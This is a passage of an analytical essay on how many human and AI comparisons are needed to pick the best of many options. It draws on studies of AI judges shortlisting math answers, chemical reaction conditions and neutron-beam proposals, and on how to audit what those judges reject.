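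Part of the checking needs no human judgment. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. But someone still has to confirm that the Lean version proves what the paper claims. For example, a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, though.

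Mathematicians could reject some manuscripts quickly, but often for reasons unrelated to whether the results were correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions an expert who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. Yet Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, according to Infobae. Rejecting manuscripts for their writing saves time only because it skips checking whether the results are correct, so if Sutherland is right, it would throw out many correct ones.

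Like the code reviewers, the mathematicians mainly want to know whether each item is correct. Choosing the most important one is a different task and could take much less time. Suppose experts compare only the statements of the 372 results, take ten minutes per comparison and are right 70% of the time. A knockout with rising leads would then take about 5,500 comparisons, or just over 900 hours. That is about 115 person-days, compared with the 7,440 needed to understand everything at Kogler's pace.

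The winner might be wrong, so someone would have to check it and move on to the next candidate if it failed. If more than half of the results are right, and importance is unrelated to correctness, this takes fewer than two checks on average, or under 40 person-days. Bold claims may well be wrong more often than modest ones, which would raise the number of checks, but even ten checks would take only 200 person-days.

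## Tests of AI judges that shorten the list for people

If nobody has time to compare 1,000 proposals, an AI judge (an AI model that makes comparisons in place of a person) can cut them to a shortlist for a person to choose from. This is similar to having ordinary workers filter options for experts, except that the filtering takes almost no human time.

### Two chances, multiplied

The best option has to survive the cut, and the person then has to find it on the shortlist:

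$$P(\text{best chosen}) = P(\text{best survives}) \times P(\text{person finds it, if it survives}).$$

Suppose an AI judge cuts 1,000 options to 20 and keeps the best one 80% of the time, and a person then picks it out with 95% probability if it was kept. Together they find the best option 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time. At p = 0.3, the person needs at least 4.7 comparisons for each losing option, or about 90 in all, compared with about 4,700 for the full set. A knockout in which the lead needed to win a match rises from five to nine takes about 270 comparisons, or four and a half hours at one minute each. It finds the best of the 20 options 97.5% of the time, which raises the overall success rate to 78%.

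If the AI judge drops the best option, the person can't recover it. Raising the person's chance of picking the best option from the shortlist from 95% to 99% lifts the overall chance of finding it only from 76% to 79%, while raising its chance of making the shortlist from 80% to 90% lifts the overall chance to 85.5%. The shortlist is also harder to judge than the full set, because its options are probably close in quality. If the person's error rate on these pairs is 0.4, the minimum number of comparisons rises from 90 to about 380.

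### Eight answers and five votes

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) tested how well AI judges pick one answer out of eight. One AI model wrote the answers to each question, and another, usually smaller, judged them in a knockout. The judging model decided each match with five votes, each following a different instruction, such as to compare the two answers' logic, factual accuracy or mistakes. For each vote, the model saw the pair in both orders. If its preference changed, the vote went to one of the two answers at random.

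The questions were 243 competition math problems, 300 multiple-choice questions from the very hard test Humanity's Last Exam, and 600 chess tasks, half requiring a legal move and half the best move. In 14 of 15 combinations of task and answer-writing model, the knockout did better than three alternatives: taking the most common answer, using a trained scoring model, and having the five judges approve or reject each answer separately. When GPT-5.2 wrote the answers to the legal-move task, the knockout chose a correct one 70% of the time, compared with 62% for separate approval and 53% for the most common answer.

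Guan and Du also compared tournament formats on this task. In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs answers with similar win-loss records, and in double elimination an answer is eliminated after two losses. For 80% of the questions, at least one of the eight answers was right, so no format could score above 80%.

| Format | Matches | Right answer chosen | Same, if one was available |
|---|---|---|---|
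| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% | 87.9% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% | 90.4% |
| All pairs | 28 | 75.7% | 94.6% |

Guan and Du conclude that the plain knockout is good enough given how few comparisons it needs. The small leads of the Swiss and double-elimination formats may be luck, since redrawing the knockout's bracket five times moved its score between 68.7% and 71.3%. On the best-move task, the order of the three elimination formats changed with the writing model. The lead from comparing all pairs looks too large to be luck, and this method more than halved the share of right answers that the judges lost. That matters for a shortlist because AI comparisons are cheap, but Guan and Du report the result for only one task and one writing model.

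When a right answer met a wrong one, the five votes favoured the right answer in 78% to 92% of matches, depending on the task and the writing model. This is more accurate than a person with p = 0.3, but not accurate enough for a long knockout. To get from 1,000 options to 20, the best option has to win five or six matches. It survives about 63% of the time if the judge is right in 92% of matches, and about 25% of the time if the judge is right in 78%. Keeping it 80% of the time requires about 96% accuracy. The judging models dated from 2025, so newer ones may come closer to that. But telling a right answer from a wrong one is probably easier than telling the best option from one nearly as good.

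Most failures happened because none of the answers was right, and Guan and Du rightly don't count these against the judges. For a shortlist, it matters more how often the judges discarded a right answer. In a version with 16 answers from GPT-5.2, they did this on only one of 40 problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics contest, but on 38 of 84 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The filter was therefore less reliable on the expert questions, where a person would most want help. Keeping the last few answers for a person to choose from would have saved some of the discarded right answers, but the experiment had no human second stage.

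### Five thousand reaction conditions cut to fifty

A chemist who wants to run a reaction has to choose a catalyst, solvents and other reagents. In *From What to Why*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built ChemMAS, which collects up to 5,000 possible combinations from a database of past reactions and cuts them to 50. It pairs the combinations at random, has a panel of four AI agents debate each pair and vote, and repeats this with the winners until 50 are left. Cutting 5,000 combinations to 50 takes 4,950 matches, and each survivor has to win six or seven.

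Yang and colleagues tested the system on reactions with known conditions, measuring the similarity between the molecules it suggested and the recorded ones from 0 to 100%. The average similarity for its first suggestion ranged from 73.6% for the second reagent to 88.3% for the first reagent. Giving each combination a single score instead of running a knockout tournament lowered similarity by 2 to 4 percentage points. Replacing the debate with one agent's reasoning lowered it by 12 to 25 points, so the quality of each comparison mattered much more than the choice between a tournament and a scoring system.

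These figures do not give the chance that the best combination stays on the list. A similarity of 80% can come from a molecule that resembles the right one but doesn't work, and the recorded conditions may not be the best ones for the reaction. The database search can also drop the best combination before any match takes place. Here too, no chemist made a final choice from the 50.

### Competing for time on a neutron beam

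The Spallation Neutron Source, a US research facility in Tennessee, receives 500 to 600 or more proposals about twice a year from scientists seeking to use its neutron beams. At most three experts review each proposal, and each expert reviews up to nine. Giving 550 proposals three reviews each would need 1,650 reviews and at least 184 reviewers. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each review takes roughly an hour.

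An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared every pair of past proposals for the same instrument and period, covering three instruments over 20 periods. The Bradley-Terry model then turned the results into rankings. An instrument typically had 30 to 70 proposals, which form 435 to 2,415 pairs. Each comparison cost about half a cent, while a human review cost about $55. At that price per comparison, all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 short proposals would cost about $2,300.

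Ding and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the AI and human rankings varied from 0.2 to 0.8 and was usually around 0.6. It rose to at least 0.5 in every case once they removed the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements, but removing disagreements would raise almost any correlation. They also used the AI score to break ties between human scores, and vice versa, which makes the rankings look somewhat more alike than they are.

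Ding and colleagues also checked which accepted proposals led to publications, since a ranking can agree with reviewers and still be wrong. Their measure averages 0.5 for a random order and is higher if productive proposals rank near the top. On one instrument the AI ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474, and on another they scored 0.542 and 0.514. They conclude that the AI model did no worse than the reviewers. But with scores this close to 0.5, neither ranking predicted publications much better than chance, so the similar scores are weak evidence for either. Rejected proposals got no beam time, so nobody knows what they would have produced.

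### How long the shortlist should be

The table converts rank correlations into rough chances that the best option makes the shortlist. These chances assume that quality is normally distributed among 1,000 options, and that the AI judge's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The last column gives a lower bound on the number of human comparisons then needed to find the best of the shortlist with 95% probability at p = 0.3.

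| Shortlist | Survival at correlation 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | Human comparisons, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 48% | 82% | 90 |
| 50 | 37% | 67% | 94% | 233 |
| 100 | 53% | 81% | 98% | 470 |
| 200 | 71% | 92% | over 99% | 945 |

The 80% survival rate in the first example therefore requires a correlation of about 0.8, the highest that Ding and colleagues found. An AI judge with the more usual correlation of 0.6 needs a shortlist of about 100 to reach the same rate. That adds about 380 comparisons to the person's minimum, which is still few compared with the number needed to judge all 1,000 options.

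The neutron study measured the AI judge's correlation with reviewers, but the correlation that matters is with true quality. If the reviewers' correlation with quality is 0.75 and their errors are unrelated to the AI judge's, an observed 0.6 implies about 0.8 for the AI judge. If the AI judge and the reviewers favor the same irrelevant features, the AI judge's correlation with quality could be well below 0.6.

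### Learning a comparison rule from examples

Yang and colleagues trained their judges on recorded reactions, whereas the other two tests used general-purpose models with written instructions. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study when a judge can learn to compare options from examples alone. "Inference-time alignment" here means choosing among a model's outputs when the model is used, without retraining it.

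In their setting, every option is either good or bad, and the aim is to return any good one. Each training example is a task with k options, all correctly labelled. The procedure takes one random pair from each example, keeps the pairs with one good and one bad option, and learns a comparison rule from them. On a new task, it compares all pairs and returns the option with the most wins. If the rule is right on every pair of a good and a bad option, the winner must be good, because with B bad options, each good option wins at least B times and each bad one wins at most B − 1 times.

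A rule for comparing options can succeed where labels learned from past decisions fail. For example, a funder might accept any proposal within a spending limit that changes unpredictably from one call for proposals to the next. A judge can't predict from past calls which budgets the funder will accept next. But if it always picks the cheaper of two proposals, it will end up with the cheapest, which the funder will accept if it would accept any of them.

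Whether examples are enough depends on how varied the possible rules are. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension d as the largest number of pairs for which the possible rules allow every combination of winners. In the funder's case d is 0, because no rule favours the more expensive proposal over the cheaper one, and the judge needs no examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a judge can learn to choose reliably if d is finite. If d is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case, because any combination of answers on new pairs can still be possible after the judge has seen the examples.

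For finite d of at least 1, a sufficient number of examples is a constant times

$$\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\ln^2\frac{dk}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here ε is the permitted chance of returning a bad option on a new task, and δ is the chance that training goes wrong. The k² appears because the permitted error has to cover all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The set must also be large enough to contain a good option. If each option is good with probability γ, ln(2/ε)/γ options are enough.

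For example, if half of the options are good and ε = δ = 0.05, a set of eight is enough. With d = 10, the formula gives about 700,000 examples times the constant, which the proof does not specify. The matching lower bound shows only that some cases need more than d/(4k²) examples, which is 0.04 here, so the true requirement could be far smaller. If it is near the upper bound, labelling them would take far more human judgments than the 15,100 comparisons of a full knockout, and training would be worthwhile only if one rule were used for many selections. The proof also assumes error-free labels. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what happens when options have degrees of quality and people only compare them.

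### Errors that every comparison shares

The main objection to AI judges is that they repeat the same errors across pairs, as reviewers do when they share a bias towards confident prose. Spending $2,300 on all 499,500 comparisons removes the effect of chance, but the bias stays in the ranking. In the table above, an AI judge whose correlation with quality levels off at 0.6 keeps the best option on a shortlist of 20 about 48% of the time, however many more comparisons it makes. The problem may be worse when the same model writes the options and judges them, since Guan and Du cite work showing that AI judges may favour their own writing.

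Guan and Du's experiment supports the objection. They replaced the five specific instructions with a general question about which solution was better, asked either once or five times per match. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's answers.

| Task | General question, once | General question, five times | Five specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
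| Harvard-MIT mathematics | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Legal chess moves | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Asking an AI judge the same question five times raised its accuracy by at most about three percentage points. One would expect a larger gain if the judge's errors were independent. For example, if each answer had a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five would be right 84% of the time.

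The table also supports the usual remedy of varying the judges. Asking five specific questions scored 4 to 13 points higher than repeating one question five times, with the same number of votes. Guan and Du attribute this to less correlated errors, but the specific questions may simply have been better, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Some shared errors can be corrected directly once someone has found them. GPT-5-mini, which judged GPT-5.2's answers, chose the answer it saw first only 32% to 36% of the time, and showing each pair in both orders cancels that bias. Users can also add their own questions. When Guan and Du added one about conciseness and gave it triple weight, the chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter. Accuracy on each of the two sets of mathematics problems fell by no more than three problems at any weight. A person could add questions in the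 same way to offset a known bias toward long or confident proposals.

Changing the wording doesn't remove the underlying model's blind spots, so using several models may help more. Guan and Du cite earlier work in which panels of smaller models from different families outperformed one larger judge. How much a panel can gain depends on how much error its members share. If five judges each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores raises the best option's chance of making a shortlist of 20 from 48% to about 91%. If half of each judge's error variance is common to all of them, the chance rises only to 63%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 69%.

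### Checking what the AI judge rejected

People can look for shared errors directly by judging a random sample of the rejected options. Suppose the AI judge has rejected 980 of 1,000 options, some of which belonged on the shortlist. The formula used earlier to size a random sample also gives the number of checks needed to find at least one of these wrongly rejected options.

| Good options among the 980 rejected | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
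|---|---|
| 50 | 56 |
| 20 | 135 |
| 10 | 253 |
| 5 | 441 |
| 1 | 931 |

For a much larger set, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the share of good options among the rejected ones. A small audit can therefore reveal that an AI judge is rejecting a whole class of good proposals, such as those in plain prose. Confirming that the judge kept the single best option would require checking nearly every rejected option.

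These counts hold only if every check is correct. If a check is one comparison with the weakest option on the shortlist, and p = 0.3, about 75 of the 253 options in the third row would win by mistake. Continuing each check until one option leads by five wins reduces this to three or four, but takes about 3,100 comparisons, more than ten times as many as the final choice from the shortlist. The audit takes far fewer comparisons if most rejected options are plainly worse. With p = 0.1, a lead of two is about as reliable, and 253 checks take around 620 comparisons.

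People can save time by first checking the options that lost narrowly. Guan and Du found that when their judges eliminated a right answer, the two recurring causes were a narrow vote and an early match against another strong answer. Ding and colleagues suggest that review committees look at the proposals on which the AI and human rankings disagree most. But checking narrow losses can miss an error that all the judges share, because such an error can produce a unanimous vote. To find those errors, people who don't have the same bias need to check a random sample.

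The organiser can estimate the survival rate by adding an option already known to be excellent and checking whether it makes the shortlist. AI comparisons are cheap, so the organiser can repeat the whole cut with a different known option each time. If 14 out of 14 survive, the true survival rate is unlikely to be below 80%, since a rate of 80% would produce that result only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). For research proposals, the obvious candidates are old proposals that led to important results, but their survival could be misleading if the AI judge's training data included those results.
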